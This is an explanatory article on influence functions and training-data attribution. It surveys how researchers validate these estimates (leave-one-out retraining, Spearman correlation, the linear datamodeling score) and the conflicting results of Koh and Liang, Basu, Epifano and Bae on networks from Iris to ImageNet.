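|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 3 | 100 |
| Damping of 0.01 | 2.97 | 50 |
| LiSSA, 100 steps, no sampling noise | 3 | 63.8 |
| Damping of 1 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Leading eigenvector only | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient dot product | 3 | 1 |

The formula ranks B as far more influential than A. Light damping and stopping the recursion early both lower B's score, but B still ranks first. With heavy damping, only the leading eigenvector, or no curvature, A ranks first.

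However, the exact inverse may not give the best prediction of what retraining would do. B's score is high because the formula predicts a large change in the parameters along a nearly flat direction, and a quadratic approximation is least reliable for large changes. A damped or truncated estimate may therefore be closer to the result of retraining, even if it is further from the formula's exact value. Nobody can tell which estimate is more accurate from the running time or from how exactly a solver converged.

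To test influence methods, Wei and colleagues measured the effects of particular examples by continuing to train finished models with and without them, averaging over 100 random orderings of the data. On the tabular datasets, some methods' scores matched the measured effects well. On CIFAR-10 and the sentiment data, most of the methods ran without difficulty, but their scores matched much less well, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may not resemble the measured effects at all.

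## How is the accuracy of an influence estimate checked?

Researchers usually check an influence method by comparing the changes it predicts in a query's loss with the actual changes from leave-one-out retraining. The measured accuracy also depends on how they retrain the model, which examples they test and how they compare the predicted and actual changes.

### Removing one example

Leave-one-out retraining from scratch starts with new random parameters and trains on all the data except one example. Because a deep network's loss has many minima, a second run can reach a different minimum whether or not the example is removed. Deng and colleagues point out that with a large dataset, models trained without one example are often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several runs.

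Retraining from the optimum means removing the example and continuing training from the trained parameters, as Koh and Liang did. This takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues trained their small MNIST network for 500,000 steps, then for 30,000 more without the example, so each check took 6% as many steps as the original training. All the runs start from the same parameters, so differences in initialisation can't affect the comparison.

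But the example has already shaped the parameters by the time it is removed, and a short extra run may not undo its effect. The procedure therefore measures the effect of removing the example after training, which may differ from the effect of never training on it. Basu and colleagues tried both kinds of retraining and found that they gave similar parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Even so, Epifano and colleagues suspect that the checking procedure causes some of the reported failures.

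Retraining from the optimum also assumes that training has finished. If it hasn't, the query's loss will change during the extra steps even if no example is removed. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through all the images, and the loss on one query fell by 0.679 while the loss on another rose by 0.066. Such changes can hide the effect of removing one image. Researchers can measure this drift with a control run that keeps the example and then subtract it. Wei and colleagues used such controls in their tests of further training.

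A third procedure, trajectory-specific leave-one-out, fixes the initial parameters and the data order, then drops the example from a particular step or pass of the original run. Unlike the other two, it can detect when the same example has a different effect early in training than late.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of predicted and actual changes lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces each number with its rank in its own list and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Both run from -1 to 1. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation of $m$ pairs is

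$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks in a pair.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can disagree badly. Suppose the predicted changes for five examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the actual changes are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 20. The Pearson correlation is 0.96, because the one large value dominates it. The Spearman correlation is 0, because the method ranked the other four examples in reverse order. Basu and colleagues prefer Spearman because people who use influence scores as explanations want the examples in the right order of importance.

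Neither measure detects an error of scale. If every estimate is exactly ten times too large, both correlations are still 1. Such errors matter to anyone who wants to know how much the loss would change, and they occur in practice. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) had to rescale the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them against actual losses, because the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

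### Why the choice of examples matters

Each check needs a training run, so researchers usually test only the examples with the highest scores. Basu and colleagues tested the top 40 for their larger MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On small MNIST they tested the top 100 images and a second group of 100 around the 30th percentile of the scores. With weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 for the top images, depending on the query, and were much lower for the second group.

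Images around the 30th percentile have nearly equal scores and small effects, so small errors can scramble their order. A test of all the training examples would consist mostly of images like these, so it could give a low correlation even for a method that reliably finds the few examples that matter.

A test of only the top images has the opposite problem, since it can't reveal an influential image that the method scored low. It can also underrate a useful method. A method might correctly pick out the 40 most influential of 50,000 images but order those 40 at random. Its correlation within the top 40 would be about zero, although its list could help someone find the source of an error. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which examples were used to calculate it.

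### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to measure. Park and colleagues used this idea in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data.

This requires a way to turn scores for single examples into a prediction for a subset. Let $\tau_i$ be the score of example $i$ for a query, with a positive sign if the example raises the output. The prediction for a subset $S$ is the sum of the scores of its members:

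$$g(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

Influence functions approximate the model's output as linear in the weights of the training examples, so the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimated effects of removing each member.

Park and colleagues computed the score as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size.
2. Train five models on each subset, with different random seeds.
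3. For each query, average the outputs of the five models, which gives 100 measured outputs.
4. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives 100 predictions.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 queries and take the mean.

The same 500 models can be used to check every attribution method on every query. The number of models doesn't grow with the training set, unlike in leave-one-out retraining.

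Here is the calculation for one query with five subsets instead of 100:

| Subset | Predicted rank | True rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is $1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$. The five subsets form ten pairs, of which the method ordered eight correctly and reversed two (A and B, and D and E).

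For a score of 0.2, the squared differences must add up to 16, as they do if the true ranks are 3, 4, 1, 2, 5. The method then puts six of the ten pairs in the right order, while guessing would get five right on average.

Five subsets are far too few to test a method, since a random ranking scores 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen. With 100 subsets, random rankings score around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found that predictions and measured outputs follow a joint normal distribution closely enough to convert between Pearson and Spearman correlations. Under that assumption, a method that scores 0.2 orders about 57% of pairs of subsets correctly and accounts for about 4% of the variance in the outputs. A method that scores 0.8 orders about 80% of pairs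 correctly and accounts for about 66% of the variance. An LDS of 0.2 can therefore be clear evidence that a method detects something real, even though the method poorly predicts the effect of any particular change to the data.

Scores from different protocols are not comparable. Ilyas and Engstrom dropped between 1% and 20% of the data instead of half. Influence functions use a linear approximation around the full training set, so dropping 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images tests that approximation much further from the full set than dropping 500 does. Smaller removals come closer to measuring the effect of a single example, but their effects are harder to separate from noise.

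### Datamodels

If the aim is to predict outputs from subsets with a sum of scores, the direct approach is to fit the scores to the outputs. This is what a datamodel does. One trains models on $m$ random subsets, records the output $f(S_j)$ for the query each time, and chooses the scores $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\sum_{i \in S_j}\beta_i - f(S_j)\right)^2 + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\beta_i|$$

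The second term, whose strength is $\gamma$, pushes the scores of unimportant examples to zero. The fit uses no gradients and makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. But it has one unknown per training example, so it needs many training runs.

Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts for the LDS because they are fitted to the quantity that the LDS tests. This makes them the natural benchmark for methods that need less computation. If a datamodel fitted on plenty of training runs reaches only a modest score, then a low score for one of these methods may be due more to the test than to the method. A datamodel's score isn't a strict upper limit, though, because the datamodel is fitted to a finite number of noisy runs.

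Datamodels and leave-one-out retraining can give different results even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a training set contains two copies of the same photograph, and the query's output is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. Removing one copy leaves the output at 1, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In random half-size subsets, the output is always 1 when a given copy is present, but only about half the time when it is absent. An unpenalised datamodel therefore gives each copy a score of about 0.5. The datamodel score seems more useful here, since the photograph does affect the query's output.

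No sum of scores can fit this case exactly, because the effect of one copy depends on whether the other is present. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different functions of the training subset can have the same individual scores, and an LDS computed only from those scores can't distinguish them. A high LDS is thus evidence that the scores add up to good predictions for typical random subsets, but it doesn't rule out strong interactions within a small group of examples.

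### The average model and this particular model

When a classifier mislabels a photograph, its owner may ask whether a certain training image is to blame. The owner could be asking how a newly trained model would behave without the image, on average over random seeds, or how this particular model would have behaved without it, given the same initial parameters and data order. Park and colleagues' protocol tests answers to the first question, but Ilyas and Engstrom argue that people often want an answer to the second.

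They show the difference by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f(S)$ be the output of a model trained on $S$, which varies with the seed, and let $\hat f(S)$ be the prediction. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f(S) - f(S))^2\right] = \left(\hat f(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(S)]\right)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(S) - \mathbb{E}[f(S)])^2\right]$$

The first term is the squared bias, which is zero if the method predicts the average output exactly. The second term is the variance of the output between seeds. No attribution method can reduce it, because the seeds vary while the data stay the same.

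Seed noise therefore limits the measured correlation. Let $\nu$ be the variance due to seeds divided by the variance of the average output across subsets. If each measured output is an average over $R$ models, then Vary and colleagues' formula for the Pearson correlation is

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{correlation with the true average}}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/R}}$$

They estimated $\nu$ by training 20 or 40 models on each of 300 or 400 half-size subsets. The last two columns below show the formula's result for a method that predicts the true average perfectly.

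| Data and model | Median $\nu$ | Highest correlation, one model per subset | Highest correlation, five models per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A perfect method would therefore score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 under the five-model protocol. The limit is much less restrictive for the two language models, perhaps because their training starts from the same pretrained parameters each time. Training more models per subset raises the limit but takes a lot of compute. Vary and colleagues estimate the seed variance from as few as two models per subset and subtract it. The same approach also reproduced the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs.

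Seed noise matters even more when fewer examples are removed. If the effects of examples are additive, removing 1% of the data instead of half makes the variance across subsets about 25 times smaller. With the same seed noise, $\nu$ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and the highest possible correlation with five models per subset would fall to about 0.23.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the seed, which keeps the initial parameters and the order of the data the same, and setting the weights of examples outside the subset to zero. The same subset then always gives the same model, so the variance term is zero and a correlation of 1 is possible in principle. It may still be unachievable in practice if small changes to the data weights have erratic effects on the trained model.

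Perfect answers for each model also give the average answer, since one can average them over seeds. But a method might predict the average perfectly and still be wrong about the classifier that mislabelled the photograph. The fixed-seed test seems right for explaining one model's prediction, while the average is more relevant to someone deciding which data to use for future training.

### When exact scores disagree

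Seeds are only one of the choices that define an influence score. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three others: the behaviour to explain (such as the query's loss), the change to the training example (such as removal or extra weight), and the training process that produces a new model after the change. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can give different scores without either being wrong.

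To test this without approximation error, Li and colleagues used logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. This model has a single minimum, so they could compute the effects of 1,000 candidate training images on each of 1,000 queries almost exactly. They compared rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. (The five-subset example with an LDS of 0.8 has a Kendall correlation of 0.6.)

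| What changed | Comparison | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Query's loss and the correct class's lead over its closest rival | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Query's loss and the raw output for the correct class | 0.41 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
| Change to the example | Removal and a large extra weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 |
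| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

The last row matters most for comparing attribution methods. A dot product of gradients estimates the effect of one training step, while an influence function estimates the effect of training to a new minimum, and in this experiment the two rankings were almost unrelated. So a low correlation between TracIn and an influence function is not evidence that either has failed.

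A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for the behaviour and the training process. However, removing candidates and giving them extra weight produced almost unrelated rankings, with correlations of -0.05 and 0.06. This disagreement may come from a drift common to all the removal runs, like the one on ImageNet, rather than from a real difference between the two changes. Such a drift would fit the signs of the effects, which matched for only 5% to 11% of the candidates, far below the 50% expected by chance.

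The choice of behaviour also affected how well attribution scores found bad training examples. Li and colleagues gave 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set wrong labels and used attribution scores to find them. When they replaced the loss on trusted images with the raw output for the correct class, TracIn's average precision rose from 0.35 to 0.60, but LiSSA's fell from 0.54 to 0.42. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations copied from a different question. Scores based on the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores based on the loss over the explanation. Scores based on the explanation loss were better at finding the copied explanations.

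Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare an estimate with a reference that matches it in behaviour, change and training process. Much of the earlier work did not do this. If an influence estimate differs from the result of retraining from scratch, the formula may be inaccurate, or it may be a good estimate of a different quantity, such as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF is the effect of reweighting an example while the model stays close to its current parameters and outputs.

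## How accurate are the estimates on small datasets?

In a convex model, retraining from scratch and retraining from the optimum lead to the same minimum, so it hardly matters which one is used to check the estimates. Koh and Liang began their 2017 tests with a convex model, then tested models that break the formula's assumptions.

### Koh and Liang's accuracy tests

The convex model was a logistic regression that sorted MNIST images into the ten digits. It had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten classes, and its training set had 55,000 images. Koh and Liang retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a query, one at a time. The predicted changes in the query's loss closely matched the actual ones.

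A support vector machine (SVM), another kind of linear classifier, breaks the assumption that the loss has second derivatives. Its loss on an example is $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is high when the model clearly puts the example in the right class. This "hinge" loss is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero along both lines and does not exist at the kink. On an SVM that told 1s from 7s, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing images, because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to the kink.

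Koh and Liang then kept the trained SVM but computed influence with a smooth version of the loss:

$$t\log\left(1 + e^{(1-s)/t}\right)$$

This function approaches the hinge loss as $t$ goes to zero. With $t = 0.001$, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 for the 100 most influential images, and with $t = 0.1$ it was still 0.91. The result is encouraging for neural networks, many of which contain a function with the same kind of kink (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). But it may not carry over to them, because the SVM's training objective is convex and a neural network's generally isn't.

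The only non-convex model in these tests was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. The Pearson correlation for the 100 most influential images was still 0.86.

That figure is the main early evidence that influence functions work for neural networks. It comes from a network with fewer parameters than training images, while most modern image classifiers have far more parameters than images.

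### Dogs, fish and planted errors

Koh and Liang also used photographs from ImageNet, 900 of dogs and 900 of fish. Their classifier was Inception v3, a deep network with published weights. They froze every layer except the last, which made the loss convex, and trained on only 1,800 images.

They did not report a correlation with retraining for this Inception classifier. They compared its influence scores with those of an SVM that measured similarity between raw pixels, using a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly. In the SVM, influence decreased with distance in pixel space, and nearby fish images mostly helped the prediction while dog images mostly harmed it. In the Inception model, influence had much less to do with pixel distance. The most helpful images shared the distinctive markings of a clownfish, and some dog images also helped.

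A second experiment tested the scores more directly. The formula can estimate which small change to a training image's pixels would most increase the loss on a query. Koh and Liang made such changes over 100 rounds, keeping them too small to see and retraining the last layer after each round. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 335 of these 591 (57%), altering a single training image made the retrained model misclassify the test image. Altering two training images was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

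This is good evidence that the formula gets the direction of an effect right, but weaker evidence about the size, because Koh and Liang retrained after every round and could correct any error from the previous step. The attack also benefited from the small training set, and they expected it to be harder with more data.

In two other experiments, Koh and Liang planted a fault in the data and used influence scores to look for it. One experiment used a logistic regression, trained on 20,000 diabetic patients with 127 features, to predict whether patients would be readmitted to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other children, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these test children, the four remaining training children had 30 to 40 times as much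 influence as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

The other experiment used 4,147 emails and a logistic regression that detected spam. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels and simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than starting with the highest training loss or checking at random. Both models were convex, so neither experiment tested how well the method finds faults in the training data of a deep network.

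### Iris: weight decay, width and depth

In a study posted in 2020 and presented at ICLR in 2021, Basu and colleagues examined which other neural networks the method works for. They started with the Iris dataset, where using the exact Hessian rules out solver error.

Their basic network had one hidden layer of five units. They trained it for 60,000 steps on the full dataset, then removed one flower at a time and retrained from the optimum for 7,500 steps after each removal. The query was the test flower with the highest loss. They compared the predicted and actual changes for the most influential sixth of the training examples, which is at most 25 flowers.

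The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Basu and colleagues also compared the estimated size of each parameter change with its actual size, and the two differed much more without weight decay. The formula's estimate of the parameter change was therefore already inaccurate before the chain rule converted it into a change in loss.

Larger networks gave lower correlations. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by eight layers. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to higher curvature in deeper networks. More weight decay could offset some of the drop. In one deeper network, increasing the decay factor from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

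Some of these results are stronger than others. With 25 flowers, a gap like the one between 0.97 and 0.508 is very unlikely to be chance. A gap like the one between 0.82 and 0.56 would arise by chance about one time in ten, although the correlation did fall consistently as the network widened. Basu and colleagues report no statistical test for width or depth.

### From a small network to ResNet-50

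Basu and colleagues next trained a network like Koh and Liang's on a tenth of MNIST. When they used weight decay, they confirmed the earlier result for the most influential images, although the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. For eight queries with losses from the highest to the 25th percentile, the Pearson correlation was 0.91 and the Spearman correlation was 0.78.

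The estimates were accurate only for images with high influence scores, and only with a suitable amount of weight decay. They were poor for every query without weight decay, and became less accurate when the weight decay factor rose above 0.01.

Basu and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. For one query with the highest loss and one with the median loss, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. They left the small network out of the CIFAR-10 tests because it classified those images badly. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

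| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median query | MNIST, highest-loss query, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
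| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the Spearman correlation for the highest-loss query falls from 0.87 for the small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, and the Pearson correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.24. LeNet is in between, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.51, probably because the estimates were close for a few images with large effects but ordered the rest less well.

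In the table, harder data and less regularisation do not always reduce accuracy. With weight decay, the estimates for the highest-loss query were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for all five networks that Basu and colleagues trained on both datasets. They suggest that a network of a given depth has less spare capacity on CIFAR-10 because the images are harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, the estimates were more accurate without weight decay for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18, but much less accurate for LeNet and ResNet-50. Basu and colleagues used a weight-decay factor of 0.001 for every architecture, and note that each may need its own setting.

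Each number in the table comes from only 40 images, so a difference between two low correlations could well be due to chance unless it exceeds about 0.4. The gap between the small network and ResNet-50 on MNIST is easily large enough, but the gap between VGG13 and VGG14 is not, and neither are the three gains from dropping weight decay. Another indication of the noise is that LeNet's Spearman correlation on MNIST was 0.56 ± 0.11 when Basu and colleagues trained it with four different optimisers.

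The table therefore supports the claim that the estimates were much less accurate for large networks than for a very small one on MNIST. It does not show that depth was the cause, because ResNet-50 also differs from the small network in parameter count, architecture and how its loss changes near the minimum. Basu and colleagues write that the precise reasons are hard to establish.

### CIFAR-100 and the removal of groups

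Basu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from several random initialisations, with a weight decay of 0.0005. They tested queries with the highest losses and queries with losses near the median, and the estimates were poor. In a test with several queries, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 and the Spearman correlation was 0.11. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture had reached Spearman correlations of 0.26 and 0.42.

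Both datasets have the same number of training images, so that number cannot explain this drop. Each image also makes up a larger share of its class in CIFAR-100, which might make the effect of removing it larger and easier to predict. However, the weight decay and the queries differed, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

Basu and colleagues also looked at the training images with the highest scores. For one CIFAR-100 query, four of the top five resembled the query image, but for another, the top five looked quite different from it. On CIFAR-10, the top five images for a photograph of an aeroplane were all aeroplanes, but the top images for a bird included deer. Similar images do not prove that the scores are accurate, because removing those images from the training set might hardly change the prediction. Images that look irrelevant may also matter, as with Koh and Liang's helpful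 dogs.

Earlier studies had found influence functions fairly accurate at estimating the effect of removing whole groups of training examples from linear and convex models, even when the removal changed the model substantially. Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were similarly accurate for a small network trained on Iris only when the groups were small. For ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, depending on group size.

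They describe these group results as preliminary. The results are harder to attribute to noise than those for single images, because removing a group usually has a larger effect. But a larger change to the data also tends to make the linear approximation less accurate, so a low correlation for a group could come from an approximation error that would be negligible for a single image.

### Epifano and colleagues' replication

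Epifano and colleagues thought that the effects of depth and width on Iris might be due to chance. In their 2023 study, they repeated the experiment 50 times for each network size, with and without weight decay. They also tried two other ways to make training more stable: stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters from several points in training, and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value.

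Epifano and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation for any type of network. Regularisation did make the estimates more accurate, as Basu and colleagues had found, and the Bayesian networks gave the most accurate estimates in almost every case. Epifano and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Basu and colleagues about network size to the lack of repetition and statistical testing in the earlier study.

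Fifty repetitions are an improvement, but the two studies ran different experiments. Epifano and colleagues computed influence from the last layer only, and retrained just that layer after removing a flower. For an ordinary classifier, that makes the problem convex however deep the network is, so the theory predicts good estimates for deep networks too. Basu and colleagues had used the Hessian of the whole network and retrained all of it, so their estimates also had to account for changes in the earlier layers.

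The studies also tested different training examples. Epifano and colleagues removed the 40 with the highest loss, while Basu and colleagues removed those with the highest estimated influence. The replication therefore gives good reason to doubt that depth harms last-layer estimates on Iris, but depth may still harm estimates that use the whole network.

On larger networks, the two studies mostly agree. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, all with weight decay, and repeated each experiment ten times. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the estimates' accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The Bayesian networks no longer had an advantage.

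Their CIFAR-10 results were worse than those of Basu and colleagues, who reported correlations of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13 with the highest-loss query. This may be because they used last-layer influence. If retraining also changed the earlier layers, the estimates left out part of the effect, but the paper is unclear about which layers they retrained on these datasets.

### Is Spearman correlation to blame?

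Epifano and colleagues argue that the fall in accuracy may come from the validation procedure, and they criticize its use of Spearman correlation, among other things. They compare predicted and actual changes for a small network on Iris and a fully connected network with 128 units on MNIST. The Spearman correlation is about 0.85 for both networks, even though the predicted and actual values match closely on Iris, apart from their scale, and differ considerably on MNIST.

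This is a fair warning about Spearman correlation, which ignores the sizes of the effects. But in this example the measure makes bad estimates look good, so it doesn't explain why large networks score low. Pearson correlation, which does use the sizes of the effects, was similarly low in Basu and colleagues' experiments, at 0.24 for ResNet-50 on MNIST and 0.15 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

### Is retraining from the optimum to blame?

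The objection to retraining as a test is stronger. Epifano and colleagues tracked the query's loss while they retrained each model without one example. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they interpret as the model leaving the minimum where the original training ended. The formula describes a small change around that minimum, so a model that moves to another one is no longer a fair test. But they report no control run that kept the example, so further training alone may explain the jumps.

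Basu and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also retrained from scratch, got similar parameters and correlations, and concluded that retraining from the optimum was a good approximation.

Their check is weaker than it seems, because removing one example may also change the parameters very little. A small difference between the procedures could therefore still be as large as the effect being measured. Two noisy procedures can also have similar correlations with the estimates without agreeing about any particular image. A better check would compare the two measured effects for each image. The paper also does not name the dataset when it discusses this check, so it is unclear whether the agreement extends to the larger networks.

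A separate study makes the comparison for several networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, used a tenth of MNIST and removed training images chosen at random, one in each of 20 runs. They compared the influence estimates with both kinds of retraining and with the PBRF, which keeps the model close to its current parameters and outputs. Their retraining from scratch began from the same initial parameters as the original run. These are the Spearman correlations:

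| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the optimum | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

For AlexNet and VGG13, the first two columns are far apart, and in opposite directions. They would be similar if the two kinds of retraining measured the same effect. With 20 images, chance alone would usually give a correlation between about -0.45 and 0.45, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these two results. They support Epifano and colleagues' suspicion that the outcome depends on the retraining procedure.

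But the same table shows that the estimates are little help in predicting what would have happened without a certain image. For all five networks, including the shallow one, their correlation with retraining from scratch was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates correlated much more strongly with the PBRF, which suggests that they were reasonable approximations of that quantity instead.

These low figures are compatible with the high ones for Koh and Liang's small network. Bae and colleagues chose their images at random, so most of them probably had small effects, whereas the earlier tests used the images with the highest scores. Bae and colleagues also tested fully connected networks on the same data and found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of the mismatch, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had reported.

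### Where this leaves the dispute

Depth does not seem to be a general cause of inaccurate estimates in small fully connected networks. The evidence for this is now fairly strong and comes mainly from Bae and colleagues' experiment, but the role of depth in convolutional networks is much less clear. Basu and colleagues found that estimates were much less accurate for ResNet-50 than for a network with about 2,600 parameters. On MNIST, Epifano and colleagues found that they were much less accurate for two convolutional networks, LeNet and VGG13, than for a small fully connected one. For these networks, neither study separates errors in the estimates from errors in the check used to test them.

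Epifano and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where or why the validation procedures fail. They conclude that, because the procedures are flawed, there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. This goes too far, because Basu and colleagues' comparisons are still evidence that the scores poorly predict what happens when someone deletes an image and continues training, which a user might want to know. If the procedures are unreliable, the high correlations they gave for small networks need as much scrutiny as the low ones.

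The scores may still be inaccurate even though the check was flawed, and anyone who used them to explain a ResNet in 2023 was relying on a method that nobody had validated for that purpose. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom reported a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, using a different method and a fixed seed. Their result is evidence that the effects of removing training data on a deep network can be predictable when both the estimate and the check follow the same training run.

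## What accuracy is left on ImageNet?

ImageNet has roughly 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so each image is a much smaller share of the data. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one image could measurably change a trained network. If it can't, leave-one-out retraining can't be used to check the influence estimates. They still tried it, but only on a small scale because each check required more training on the whole dataset.

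### Two test images and fifty removals for each

Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a recipe from a fast-training competition. The recipe starts with small versions of the images and enlarges them during training. The network ranked the correct class among its top five for 92.302% of the test images, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

They then picked two test images at random. One showed a kit fox and had a loss of 2.634, at the 83rd percentile. The other showed a lizard called a gila monster and had a loss of 0.081, at the 37th percentile. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so it gave "kit fox" a probability of about 7% and "gila monster" about 92%.

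For each test image, they estimated the influence of every training image with the stochastic recursion (LiSSA) and selected the 50 with the highest scores. They removed these one at a time and retrained from the optimum for two more epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. The estimates barely predicted the measured changes in loss, with Pearson and Spearman correlations below 0.15 for both test images.

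With only 50 images, a correlation that low is compatible with no relationship at all or with a true correlation as high as about 0.4. ResNet-50's Spearman correlations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were only 0.09 to 0.36, so this test does not show that the estimates are worse on ImageNet than on much smaller datasets.

### Noise in the measured effects

The measured effects were unreliable too. Basu and colleagues did a control run, training for two more epochs without removing any images. Top-5 accuracy rose only slightly, to 92.336%, but the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. The large fall must be for the kit fox, because the gila monster's loss was only 0.081 to begin with and a loss cannot be negative. The extra training therefore doubled the probability of "kit fox", from about 7% to 14%. Removing one of the 1.28 million training images is very unlikely to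 have as large an effect in most cases.

However, such a drift lowers the correlation only if it varies from run to run, for example because the images arrive in a different order. If the kit fox's loss had fallen by an extra 0.679 in all 50 removal runs, the differences between the runs would have stayed the same, and so would the correlation. But if the random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true effects of removing the 50 images have a standard deviation of 0.01, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured effects.

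Basu and colleagues report high variability among the measured effects, but one control run is not enough to distinguish the effects of removal from random variation. Several control runs with different data orders could have separated the two.

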